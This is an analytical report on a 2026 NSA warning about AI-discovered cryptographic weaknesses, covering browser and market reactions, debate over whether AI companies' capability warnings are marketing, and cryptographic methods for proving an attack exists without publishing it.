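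The list is weaker evidence than it looks because it largely restates old policy. The NSA dropped P-256 from its approved algorithms in 2015, and the recommended stopgaps are the minimum sizes from that year. Matishak and Martin pointed out that none of the methods on the list was approved for national security systems. An official who knew nothing about a new attack and only wanted to remind operators of the rules could have written almost the same list.

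The exception for 2,048-bit RSA is slightly more informative. That key length is below the 2015 minimum, and an agency that had just learned of a practical attack on RSA would be unlikely to allow short keys.

The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi agreed that the warnings seemed serious and strengthened the case for moving faster. But he told people not to panic and said the claim about 256-bit curves "remains a hypothesis", according to Cybernews. That is a fair assessment of the NSA's text, and Valsorda himself had described his method as reading between the lines.

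### What the browser makers did

The makers of Firefox and Chrome then took steps that fit Valsorda's inference. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* said nobody had told Mozilla what the discoveries were, but that Mozilla understood there had been "a substantial advance in classical cryptanalysis" of at least one widely used public-key system. "Classical" here means using ordinary computers. Mozilla did not explain how it knew.

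Mozilla's engineers are assuming that a well-resourced state could now break such a system, which would be an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets. Firefox will keep preferring the hybrid with ML-KEM. When a website doesn't support it, the browser will favour P-384 over P-256 and Curve25519. Mozilla does not believe that P-384 or 4,096-bit RSA is at immediate risk.

Google announced a more drastic change on 3 December. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Certificate authorities vouch for a website's identity by signing its certificate. Anyone who worked out an authority's private key could forge certificates for other people's websites, so an attacker able to break only a few keys would probably start with those. Chrome will still accept P-256 keys belonging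 to individual sites.

According to *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026), about one in four unexpired web certificates depends on an affected authority. Nearly all of these certificates will expire before the deadline, so most site owners will get a suitable replacement at their next renewal without noticing. The authorities have much more to do, some of it within two weeks.

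Three months is short notice. Xataka's *Chrome da solo tres meses para retirar una pieza de los certificados* compares it with Google's retirement of the hash function SHA-1, which took almost two and a half years. Google allowed 13 months even when it stopped trusting the certificate authority Symantec over serious failures.

Google gave no reason beyond "increased urgency", but it would be odd to impose this much work on certificate authorities over Christmas only because the NSA had repeated a rule from 2015. Google had also signed the companies' statement and may have known more than it published. Together with Mozilla's account of an advance on ordinary computers, this makes a weakness in 256-bit curves the most likely explanation, though it is unconfirmed. However, Google and Mozilla could both have been reacting to the same hints in the NSA's advisory, and Mozilla cited the agency's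 warning as its reason for acting.

### Guesses about the attack

Outsiders disagree widely about how practical the attack might be. Dev Ojha, a cryptographer, also suspects that there is a second, unpublished result. He guessed in Blaze Media's *Is your private data safe?* (2026) that it had lowered the cost of breaking current encryption from an impossible amount to "tens to hundreds of trillions of dollars". No government could pay that, but Mozilla assumes that a state might already be able to carry out the attack. Neither Ojha nor Mozilla has published a calculation.

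Some related research is public. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes a preprint that researchers in Bochum, Germany, released in late October. The preprint presents an algorithm for ordinary computers that recovers keys on curves like P-256 in slightly less than exponential time. The algorithm builds on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic announced separately that month. Other researchers are still checking the refutation. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it gives no estimate of the resources needed to attack P-256.

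The published formula cannot supply that estimate because it contains an unspecified constant. It gives the number of steps as 2 to the power of *c* × *b*/(log *b*)^¼, where *b* is the length of the curve's numbers in bits and *c* is the constant. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant of 1, P-256 would take about 2¹⁵² steps, more than the old attack's 2¹²⁸. With a constant of ½, it would take about 2⁷⁶. A million machines each doing a billion steps a second could finish that in two and a half years, while P-384 would take them about 160 billion years. Both constants are invented, but they show how an attack of this kind could break P-256 and leave P-384 usable. Nobody has publicly linked the preprint to what the companies told the government.

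In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) offers a more sinister theory. He suspects that the NSA had found a weakness in 256-bit elliptic curves, used it for surveillance, and decided to warn people only when AI models could find it too. His argument starts from the agency's 2015 decision to drop P-256 and bring back RSA. The NSA explained then that quantum computing had made elliptic curves a poor long-term choice, and that old RSA systems would be around for longer than it had planned. Wang objects that quantum computers threaten RSA too, so they cannot explain why the agency singled out curves.

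The theory has some basis, since the NSA breaks codes as well as making them. But the agency's explanation is plausible, particularly for anyone with old equipment to maintain, and Wang has no document or source that contradicts it. He also assumes that a language model can now produce every mathematical result humans have discovered, which nobody has demonstrated. He is more cautious about RSA, citing the Financial Times for the claim that the new discovery does not affect it.

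### What operators have to change

The NSA's instructions are fairly conventional. Operators must list where they use cryptography, move web connections to TLS 1.3 (the current version of the protocol that secures them), and replace certificates and the keys that sign software. They should isolate and monitor any system they cannot fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. New equipment needs spare memory and processing power so that it can run different algorithms later. The agency had already required new purchases for national security systems to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, 30 days after the warning.

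Replacing the key-exchange method for web traffic is relatively easy because it mostly requires software updates at both ends. According to Mozilla, more than half of Firefox's secure connections already use post-quantum encryption.

Firmware, the basic software built into a device, is much harder to fix. Before a router or a satellite accepts new firmware, it checks the manufacturer's signature. Manufacturers often build the key and program for this check permanently into a chip so that an intruder can't replace them, but then the owner can't either. If somebody learns to forge that type of signature, the device will accept malicious firmware as genuine, and an ordinary update cannot change the check. The NSA warned that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to "costly hardware replacement", according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto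 weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). The agency once estimated that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

### The limits of a warning without evidence

The NSA's assessment deserves some credence, because the agency employs people who could judge an attack on elliptic curves and has apparently seen the details. But outsiders cannot check the assessment or even say what would prove it wrong. "Significant" does not specify how many steps an attack would take or how much it would cost, and "some cryptographic systems" could mean almost anything.

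As Otto noted, officials had not said that anyone had broken current encryption, but news outlets made stronger claims. Tangermann (2026) was headlined *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, and the Post Millennial told readers that encryption without quantum resistance was now "pretty much useless".

The missing details matter much more for temporary fixes than for the main decision, whether to move to ML-KEM. Moving makes sense whether the weakness is in elliptic curves or in RSA, and would make sense even if there were no new weakness. But for a temporary fix, an administrator who takes Prince literally would avoid RSA, whereas one who follows the NSA might switch to it. Both need to know which algorithm is vulnerable, at which key sizes, and roughly how much an attack costs.

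The agencies could have named the affected family of algorithms without describing the attack. They may have feared that this would show rival laboratories where to look, but the NSA could hardly recommend algorithms to keep without hinting at which to drop. Valsorda published his guess within hours, and the next day Chrome set an industry-wide deadline for abandoning P-256 authorities. If Valsorda guessed right, other governments can too, but people who do not read cryptography blogs still have no official explanation.

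## Whether capability warnings are marketing

Outsiders could not see the evidence behind the NSA's December 2026 warning, but they could see that some of the companies endorsing it stood to profit from it. Critics had been making that complaint for years. In its strongest form, the complaint is that a warning could be true and sincere and still work as an advertisement. A model has to understand a very large program to find a flaw in it, so a warning about hacking is also a recommendation to customers who want a model for programming. The company can then ask for laws requiring tests and audits that it already pays for and smaller rivals can't afford. It can also choose who gets the model, start with its biggest customers, and describe this as a safety measure. The same company might say much less about dangers that made its product look bad.

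### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI faced this charge in February 2019 over GPT-2, a model that wrote a plausible continuation of any text. The company held back the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It immediately released the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full version, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

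News reports described an OpenAI model as too dangerous to release. OpenAI itself had called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. Some researchers objected that they could not test the model without access to it, and suspected that OpenAI wanted the publicity.

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but its outside partners had found some grounds for the original worry. Readers in a Cornell survey rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, but the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public, scored 6.72. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda.

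The fear that GPT-2 would cause a wave of fake news was at least premature. Two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August, and no obvious wave followed. The nine months without obvious misuse do not prove that the delay was pointless, since a delay that worked would have had the same result. The comparison with Mythos Preview in 2026 was easy to make because Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

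The comparison is imperfect. OpenAI's fear in 2019 was a forecast of how people would behave, which nobody could check in advance, but a browser's maker can check whether a reported flaw exists.

### The critics of 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of much the same thing in April 2026. He told a podcaster that restricting Mythos Preview while warning about it was "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared it to building a bomb and then announcing "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He also suggested that some people in the industry use safety to justify keeping AI in few hands, and said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

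Altman was talking about a competitor, and he seems to have misstated who was to receive the $100 million. Anthropic offered its partners that amount in free use before they had to pay. In September OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. This doesn't show that Altman was wrong in April, because OpenAI may have encountered the danger Anthropic had described, or it may have seen that Anthropic's warning worked well as marketing.

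In May, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, concluded that the "big hype" around Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing", in a passage quoted on bubbles.town, a site that collects blog posts. Stenberg had no rival model to sell. He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced flaws than earlier tools had. He had signed a contract for access but, after weeks of waiting, never got to use the model directly, so he based his verdict on a single scan of one project.

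Mert Mumtaz runs Helius, which provides infrastructure for the cryptocurrency Solana. He called Anthropic's lattice research a "NOTHINGBURGER that scared a bunch of people for no reason", The Block reported. He wrote this before the papers were published and repeated it afterwards. He was right that the attack threatened no system in use, but the scare came mostly from the rumour about RSA, which Anthropic had not started.

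### What investors did

Anthropic had been a public company for less than two weeks when the RSA rumour peaked. CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High* reported that it sold shares at $83 on 19 November. The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic's AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards* reported that they rose 15.5% on Monday 30 November. The rise added roughly $190 billion to the company's value, based on the number of shares implied by CoinGape's figures. Anthropic did not publish the papers until that night, so anyone who had already bought shares because of the research was acting on leaks and rumours.

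Many investors may have bought for other reasons. The shares were already up 10.5% around midday in New York, and finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) attributed this to a rebound in AI stocks. Anthropic's shares had fallen 26.5% in the four days after its listing. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, a machine-written report, mentioned an analyst's high revenue estimate and the company's addition to a major share index, which obliges some funds to buy. Comparing the price minute by minute with the news might separate these causes, but it would not show why Anthropic spoke or kept quiet.

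The timing is slight evidence against a deliberate marketing plan. Anthropic sent the lattice results to reviewers on 16 November, three days before it sold its shares. It could have published this frightening discovery before the sale to try to raise the offering price, but it did not. It may have had other reasons to wait, because nobody outside the company had checked the results yet and American law restricts what a company can say while it is selling shares.

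The larger market movements came on Thursday 3 December, the day after the NSA's warning. The figures below come from *AI Is Threatening to Swallow the Crypto Trade* (Hindustan Times), *Verschlüsselungs-Schock an der Börse* (2026, in German), CoinGape, and *Crypto market value plunges below $2 trillion after big tech encryption warning* (Lang, Westbrook and Cooper).

| Asset | Move on 3 December | Connection with the warning |
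|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | up 13% | protects web traffic; signed the companies' joint statement |
| Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike | up 14% each | sell cyber-security products |
| IBM | up 8.7% | helped develop two post-quantum standards; sells tools for the move |
| Anthropic | up nearly 9% during the day | signed the statement |
| Amazon, Microsoft | down about 2% each during the day | signed the statement |
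| Bitcoin | down 12% by 4 p.m. in New York | depends on a 256-bit elliptic curve |
| Ether | down about 4% | depends on the same curve |

A cynic would have predicted most of this, but not all of it. Amazon and Microsoft signed the same statement as Cloudflare, but their shares fell. Bitcoin and ether use the same curve to sign transactions, yet bitcoin lost about three times as much as ether. Bitcoin's developers are divided over how to replace the curve, which may explain part of the difference. Lang and colleagues reported that traders also liquidated $1.86 billion of cryptocurrency positions within 24 hours, nearly all of them bets on rising prices. Such sales can push a price down much further than the original news would. Investors were also nervous about interest rates, according to HeadTopics' *Bitcoin falls to two-year low*.

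That article also cautioned that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, "is not a neutral voice". A Forbes columnist, Paul Tassi, went further and accused him of spreading panic with vague posts, according to the Russian site 72news.ru. Prince did have something to gain. In February, a Cloudflare press release had promoted the company's post-quantum protection for corporate networks by warning that attackers were already recording traffic to decrypt later. But Cloudflare includes this protection at no extra cost, and Prince promised in 2023 never to charge for it, as *Cloudflare Aktie springt um 13%* pointed out. The company can profit only indirectly, when frightened customers sign up for its other services. Two days earlier, Cloudflare's researchers had also described Anthropic's lattice attack as purely theoretical, when a company trying to frighten customers could have presented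 it as a much greater threat.

### What the replies are worth

Defenders of the companies reply that a warning is an expensive way to advertise. Anthropic sold no model of Mythos Preview's class to the general public for two months, but investors did not seem to mind. At the end of May, with the model still restricted, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation above OpenAI's, according to Fortune's *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (2026). It was also promising a wide release within weeks. Nobody knows what the valuation would have been without the warnings, because Anthropic's sales were also growing fast. Still, the lost revenue doesn't prove good faith, because the publicity may have been worth more.

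A pause in training is harder to explain as publicity than a warning is. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve safety and security. Customers keep paying for the existing models, so the delay probably costs Anthropic much less than six weeks of revenue, which would be about $9 billion at the annual rate of $81 billion that MarketBeat gives for the end of October. The delay would still hurt Anthropic if a competitor used the time to catch up. Anthropic's warnings had also harmed its business in June, when officials who took them seriously forced Fable off the market for 18 days.

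The delay came with a request for regulation, which bears on the charge about burdening rivals. Amodei asked Congress to require risk standards, audits and independent evaluators inside companies, and to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their newest models to train successors. Anthropic had already begun applying these principles. Some observers saw this as a way to use regulation to shield the company from competitors, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *Anthropic股價狂飆16% 密碼學有重大突破、與OpenAI齊呼控管AI發展*.

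They have a point about the audits, whose cost falls hardest on small companies. The waiting period, however, would presumably hurt the leading companies most, including Anthropic, because they have the most to gain from using their newest model to build the next one. A leader may still like a rule that stops everyone else from overtaking it. Who has to comply would matter most, since a law that applied only to the few largest developers would do little to protect them from smaller competitors.

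Another reply is that outsiders have confirmed some of the claims, notably Mozilla for Mythos Preview and HAWK's designers for the attack on their scheme. This refutes the crudest version of the charge, that the companies made the capabilities up. It does not settle the question of motive, because a true claim can be excellent advertising. Confirming one claim also does not support an unconfirmed one. For example, the attack on HAWK is not evidence of how much of the 2025 espionage campaign Claude carried out.

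The companies can also argue that they would be blamed for staying silent, as happened during the November rumours, when experts said Anthropic's initial silence had added to the panic, according to Cybernews. A company that found a serious weakness and hid it would deserve much more blame. But this argument justifies only the decision to speak, not how a company words its warning.

### Truth, wording and gain

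Much of the argument makes no progress because people treat three questions as one: whether a claim is true, whether its wording is proportionate to the evidence, and whether the speaker gains from it. Stenberg's later experience shows that the answers can differ widely. In October 2026 the curl project joined a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source software. On 5 November the project received an automated email announcing 45 security vulnerabilities.

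In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes how the maintainers went through all 45 reports. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the weakness it warned about. So 41 of the reports had found a real problem, but the email's subject line had called them vulnerabilities. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". However, Anthropic had itself rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, and curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

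Anthropic gains from such a service, if only in reputation, but knowing that would not have helped anyone guess that the findings were mostly real or that the label was mostly wrong. The maintainers had to read the reports to find out. Outsiders have no report to read in Prince's case. They know that he gains, and they can reasonably complain that "no longer a drill" is much more alarming than the official finding of no immediate and widespread threat. But his shareholding has no bearing on whether the discovery is as serious as he implied.

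People offering reassurance often have a financial interest too. Michael Saylor told investors on 3 December that bitcoin could upgrade its cryptography. His company, Strategy, says it owns about 4% of all bitcoin, according to CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why*. Its shares fell almost 15% that day. The co-chief executive of Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, called the fears overblown. Both may be right, but anyone who discounts Prince because he sells security should discount them too, which would leave few confident voices.

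A speaker's interest in a claim is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. Exaggeration does damage even when the underlying claim is sound, because the people who check such claims lose patience. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part in Anthropic's scans if the findings stayed this trivial. At the time, his team had still not fixed 11 of the bugs the service had correctly found.

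## Proving a result without publishing the attack

A company that has found a dangerous attack can offer evidence of it without publishing instructions. Cryptographers developed several ways to do this long before AI companies needed them. The methods prove very different things, and some show only that a document existed on a certain date.

### Hash commitments

In April 2026 Anthropic published hashes, or digital fingerprints, of some of its secret findings. SHA-256, a standard way of making hashes, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the h gives a string beginning 185f8db3. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and there is no known practical way to find a second document with the same hash.

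If a company posts a report's cryptographic hash on 1 April and the report itself in August, readers can hash the report and confirm that the company had exactly that text in April. The text may still be false, since a false claim can be hashed as easily as a true one. A company could also post hashes of ten contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true, so readers should ask what the other hashed texts say.

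Companies could make more use of hashes for test scores and capability thresholds than they have so far. If a company publishes a hash of its questions and pass marks before testing a model, it cannot secretly change them afterwards.

Short documents are a poor choice for hashing because people can guess them, as happened with the title of Anthropic's main lattice paper. Scott Aaronson attributed the hash of that title to Charles Hoskinson, but Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026) reproduces a post by the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi that contains a hash and was made less than an hour before the matching title appeared. Even if nobody had guessed the title, Kobeissi's hash could have shown only that he knew it. A hash of the whole paper would have shown that he had the paper, and nobody could have guessed the full text.

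### Public challenges

Some problems are very hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check, so a person can prove they can solve one by posting the answer. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and invited people to factor them. Anyone who finds one of the primes can post it, and everyone else can check it by division.

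On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". He was right, and no larger number from the RSA Factoring Challenge had been factored in public. His only explanation was "good old paper and pencil". He can't have found the factor by trying primes at random, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* presumed, because there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes of that length.

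Lu published his method six days later. Until then, anyone could confirm the answer, but outsiders could not tell whether Lu had found a new way of breaking RSA or had just used a lot of chips. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that he used the number field sieve, the best published algorithm for factoring numbers of this size. The calculation took about 4,900 days of graphics chip time, split among many chips running at once, and would have cost about $414,000 at market prices. AI agents helped write and tune the code.

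The Anthropic engineer Steve Weis factored a slightly larger number, RSA-896, that same month with Claude's help. (RSA-896 is named for its 896 binary digits, while RSA-260 is named for its 260 decimal digits, or 862 in binary.) Weis used up to 2,048 high-end chips for about ten days, or at most about 20,500 chip-days, roughly four times Lu's total. The usual formula for the number field sieve predicts that RSA-896 takes about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260. The comparison is rough because the chips and software may have differed, but a new method should have taken far less work than the formula predicts. The Straits Times reported that the work had not produced a faster way to break modern encryption.

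Weis's success still misled people. When he posted the link to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) in November, onlookers who remembered RSA-896 assumed that Anthropic had now broken RSA-2048, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic's Claude-Found Cryptography Breakthrough Won't Affect RSA, Says Nadim Kobeissi*. RSA-2048 is far harder to break. Cook's *New RSA number factored* puts the security of an 862-bit key at 74 bits and that of a 2,048-bit key at 107, and the 33-bit difference means about 8.6 billion times as much work. At Lu's prices, that would cost roughly $3.6 quadrillion, about 30 times what the world produces in a year.

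Records set with known methods are useful for a different reason. People need them to decide how long keys should be, as Nadia Heninger explained when her French and American team factored RSA-250 in 2020 using 2,700 years of processor time (*New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020)). Lu's result is useful in the same way, since he estimated that he had reduced the computation needed for the longest stage by a factor of about ten.

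A factor of the 2,048-bit number on the list would be much more significant. No budget is large enough to find one with the known method on ordinary computers, so the factor alone would be strong evidence of a new method, a large quantum computer or a leak of the original primes. Asking for a factor would also settle false claims quickly. D P (2023), in *Scientist claims to have broken RSA 2048, is this for real?*, asked NIST's cryptography forum about a LinkedIn post that announced such a break using a form of quantum computing. The person making the claim needed to post only one prime to prove it.

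It matters who chooses the number to be factored. Some supposed records in quantum factoring used numbers whose two primes were almost equal, which makes the problem trivial. The square root of 10,403, for example, is just under 102, and the whole numbers on either side of 102 are the factors, 101 and 103. The researchers Neuhaus and Gutmann have drawn up criteria for judging such records fairly, according to ZHAW, a Swiss university.

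Even when an RSA number is chosen honestly, somebody once knew its primes. An elliptic-curve challenge can avoid this if the challenger picks the end point by hashing a public text, such as tomorrow's newspaper headline. Nobody then knows in advance how many times to add the starting point to itself to reach that point.

On one toy curve, the starting point is (5, 1) and the end point selected using the headline might be (13, 7). The answer is 8, which anyone can check by doubling the starting point three times to get (6, 3), (3, 1) and then (13, 7). On a curve of the size used today, the check needs a few hundred such steps and takes a computer a fraction of a second.

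After the NSA's warning in December, many people suspected that a working attack on 256-bit curves existed. A company with such an attack could prove it by solving the challenge, without explaining how the attack works, but it would also reveal to every rival that the attack exists. Solving the challenge takes as much work as attacking a real key, so if the attack cost trillions of dollars, nobody could afford the demonstration. A smaller curve would be cheaper to solve, but readers would have to trust the company's estimate of how the cost grows with the size of the curve.

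### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince a checker that they know a secret without revealing it. Suppose Alice claims to know a number whose square leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 55. (It is 17, because 17 × 17 = 289.) She picks a random number, say 8, squares it, divides by 55 and sends Bob the remainder, 9. Bob tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks for the random number and checks that 8 squared leaves 9. If it lands tails, he asks for the remainder of the random number multiplied by her secret, and she sends 26, the remainder of 8 × 17. Bob checks that 26 squared and 9 × 14 leave the same remainder, 16.

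Alice uses a new random number each time, so neither answer helps Bob find the 17. If she were bluffing, she could prepare for heads or for tails but not for both, and Bob would catch her about half the time. A bluffer has about one chance in a million of passing all 20 rounds. Bob could find a secret this small by trial and error, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

On 31 March 2026 Google published a much more elaborate proof of this kind. Babbush and Neven (2026) estimated in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that a future quantum computer could break a 256-bit elliptic curve in a few minutes with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. The estimate depended on two new quantum circuits, or sequences of elementary operations, which Google and its academic partners kept secret so as not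 to help attackers. Babbush and Neven still wanted to give evidence, because an unsupported estimate can itself damage the public confidence that gives a cryptocurrency much of its value.

Google wrote a program that simulates a secret circuit, tests it on 9,024 inputs and counts its qubits and operations. Google ran the program inside software that produces a cryptographic proof that the program finished without finding an error. The test inputs came from a hash of the circuit, so Google could not select easy ones. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* (2026) explained that a circuit that gave wrong answers for more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability of about 2⁻¹³⁰.

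Symbolic Software, a cryptography firm, also described the proof's limits. The proof covers only one step, the addition of two points on the curve, and a complete attack would need 28 of these additions plus other operations. The estimate of 500,000 qubits depends on engineers keeping error rates low in a machine far larger than any they have built. Outsiders can confirm the claim Google chose to prove, but cannot study the circuits for mistakes or improvements. The firm called the result a strong signal but not conclusive evidence, and worried that less credible organisations would also start asking people to trust proofs of attacks nobody could inspect. It still advised its clients to build new systems with post-quantum cryptography, because moving too early is much easier to recover from than moving too late.

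Ivezic (2026) was more enthusiastic, telling NIST's forum in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* that for this type of claim such a proof was arguably stronger than ordinary peer review. Two weeks later, *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, made that harder to believe. It presented a forged proof of a better circuit, which Google's own software accepted.

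The mathematics of the proof was sound, but Google's program had bugs. The program used one table to count each operation and another to carry it out, and an invalid code made it carry out an operation without counting it. It also let a circuit erase a qubit by using it as both the input and the output of one operation, which a real quantum computer could not do. These bugs made the forged circuit appear to need 1,164 qubits, slightly fewer than Google's best, and none of the most resource-intensive operations, of which Google needed at least 2.1 million. A forger could have used the same counting bug to claim any plausible number instead of an absurd zero.

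Google fixed the program, and Trail of Bits said the bugs did not affect the company's scientific claims. Google deserves some credit for the discovery because it had published the program in enough detail for someone to find the bugs. But a reader of a zero-knowledge proof has to trust a lot of ordinary software.

By June, other researchers had reproduced and improved on the circuits that Google had kept secret, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Their work probably supports Google's estimate better than the proof did. It also suggests that Google revealed something useful by announcing exactly how small a circuit could be. Trail of Bits had already used the published figures and older papers to infer that the main saving was probably in the step that divides one number by another.

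The same technique could in principle prove that a software flaw exists. The secret would be a malicious file, and the proof would show that a particular version of a program misbehaves when it opens the file. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the program, so proving a flaw in a large program would take a lot of computing power. The maintainer would still need the file to fix the flaw.

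### Machine-checked proofs

Lean, the language Anthropic used for the main claims in its lattice papers, relies on a small core program to check each step of a proof. Readers who trust that program do not have to follow the proof, whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

Anyone relying on a Lean proof still has to read the theorem. If its definition of "weak keys" accidentally describes no keys, Lean will accept a proof that an attacker can recover every weak key in ten steps, because there are no counterexamples. A theorem can also depend on a false assumption. For example, Lean could have accepted a proof of Cong Ling's failed attack on HAWK if the theorem had listed the faulty assumption as a condition.

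A correct theorem about an attack's asymptotic running time also gives little information about how many steps the attack needs for a real key. *Nature* made this point about factoring during the RSA rumours, as unwire.hk's *OpenAI、Anthropic 傳突破 RSA 加密技術* (2026) reported. A polynomial-time method that took *n*¹⁰ steps for a key of *n* binary digits would need 2¹¹⁰ steps for RSA-2048, more than the 2¹⁰⁷ in Cook's estimate for existing methods. Knodel wrote more generally in her essay on the November rumours that a formally verified proof does not necessarily establish "the security implications attributed to it".

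Machine-checked proofs also don't keep an attack secret, because anyone who can run the check has the full argument. In a private disclosure, they mainly save reviewers time. If a company gives reviewers a complete Lean proof, they can concentrate on the definitions and the resources the attack requires instead of spending weeks on the argument, as happened with the AES attack.

Mathematics already has a serious shortage of human checkers. In early December, Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* that nobody had yet verified the AI-assisted proofs of several famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis.

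### Trusted reviewers

Reviewers who read the full attack in confidence can answer questions that none of these techniques cover. They can ask for a demonstration on a key they have just made, look for a more efficient version, and judge whether the attack threatens anyone. CIRG's members did some of this for the lattice papers when they estimated the resources needed to attack the actual standards. Everyone else has to trust the reviewers, so it matters what the reviewers saw, who chose them, and whether they could have published an unfavourable verdict.

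A specialist can review a mathematical paper fairly easily from the text alone. Checking a claim about a model requires much more access than Katie Moussouris had when she reviewed Amazon's report on Fable. A government institute can run its own tests if the company provides the model, preferably with its safeguards off. An evaluator working inside the company could also look at its failed experiments and logs, including the logs of the 2025 espionage campaign.

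An inside evaluator might also be able to say what else the company has found, which no review of a finished paper can show. The Straits Times reported that analysts at the newsletter SemiAnalysis thought cryptography was "ominously absent" from OpenAI's recent mathematical results and wondered what the laboratories were keeping back. This is a guess based on that absence, but outsiders have no way to refute it.

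The people with the best access tend to be the least independent. An evaluator who works inside the company needs its goodwill to keep that access, and probably comes to like the people being evaluated. Government testers are not paid by the company, but they may have political reasons to be harsh or lenient, and intelligence agencies may want to use an attack. Academic reviewers have less at stake, though they still rely on the company to send them the next result. It would help if the company agreed in advance to let reviewers publish their conclusions, whatever they were, along with who paid them and what they were not allowed to see. Reviewers could also publish a hash of the paper they read, so that others could later check that the company had released the same version.

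Adding reviewers reduces the chance of a mistake but raises the chance of a leak. Kobeissi got hold of Anthropic's main lattice paper before its release, and he kept the details to himself because he did not want to be "rude to the authors", according to CoinGape. Courtesy was enough for a paper that endangered nobody, but it would do very little to keep a practical attack on bank encryption secret.

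Confidentiality also stops the best-informed people from correcting rumours. On 30 November Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, could say only that it was "currently looking like" the result did not concern RSA. According to Tom's Hardware, Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the laboratories' silence had made the affair "a clown show". A confidentiality agreement could solve much of this problem by letting reviewers state at any time which systems a result does not affect.

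The table matches these methods to the five kinds of claim that AI companies have made.

| Kind of claim | Evidence that does not require publishing the attack | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A software vulnerability or exploit | Confirmation from the software's maintainer; a hash to fix the date; in principle, a zero-knowledge proof that a secret file triggers the flaw | How dangerous the flaw is in practice, and whether the company's other findings are as good |
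| An attack seen in the wild | Confirmation from victims; an evaluator's recount of the company's logs | What the attackers did outside the company's products, and who they were |
| A weakness in an algorithm | A solved public challenge if the attack is practical; otherwise a zero-knowledge proof of its main step, or confidential review with a machine-checked proof | Whether it works at full size, what it costs, and whether others will find it soon |
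| A test score | A rerun by an outside institute with access to the same model; a hash of the questions and scoring rules, posted before the test | Whether the test resembles real systems |
| A capability threshold | Tests by a government institute or embedded evaluators on the model without its safeguards; a hash of the pass marks, posted before the test | Whether the results justify the company's judgement |

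## Consulting governments before publication

Even if a company can prove that it has a dangerous attack without publishing it, it still has to decide whom to tell first. When Anthropic released its attacks on HAWK and reduced AES in July 2026, it wrote that it would be "prudent" to consider what researchers should do about an attack that endangered systems in use. It did not propose an answer, which it thought would need input from academia, government and industry. By 2 December, when US agencies confirmed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting encryption in use, at least some companies had been forced to decide whom to tell.

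### The PHP flaws of October 2026

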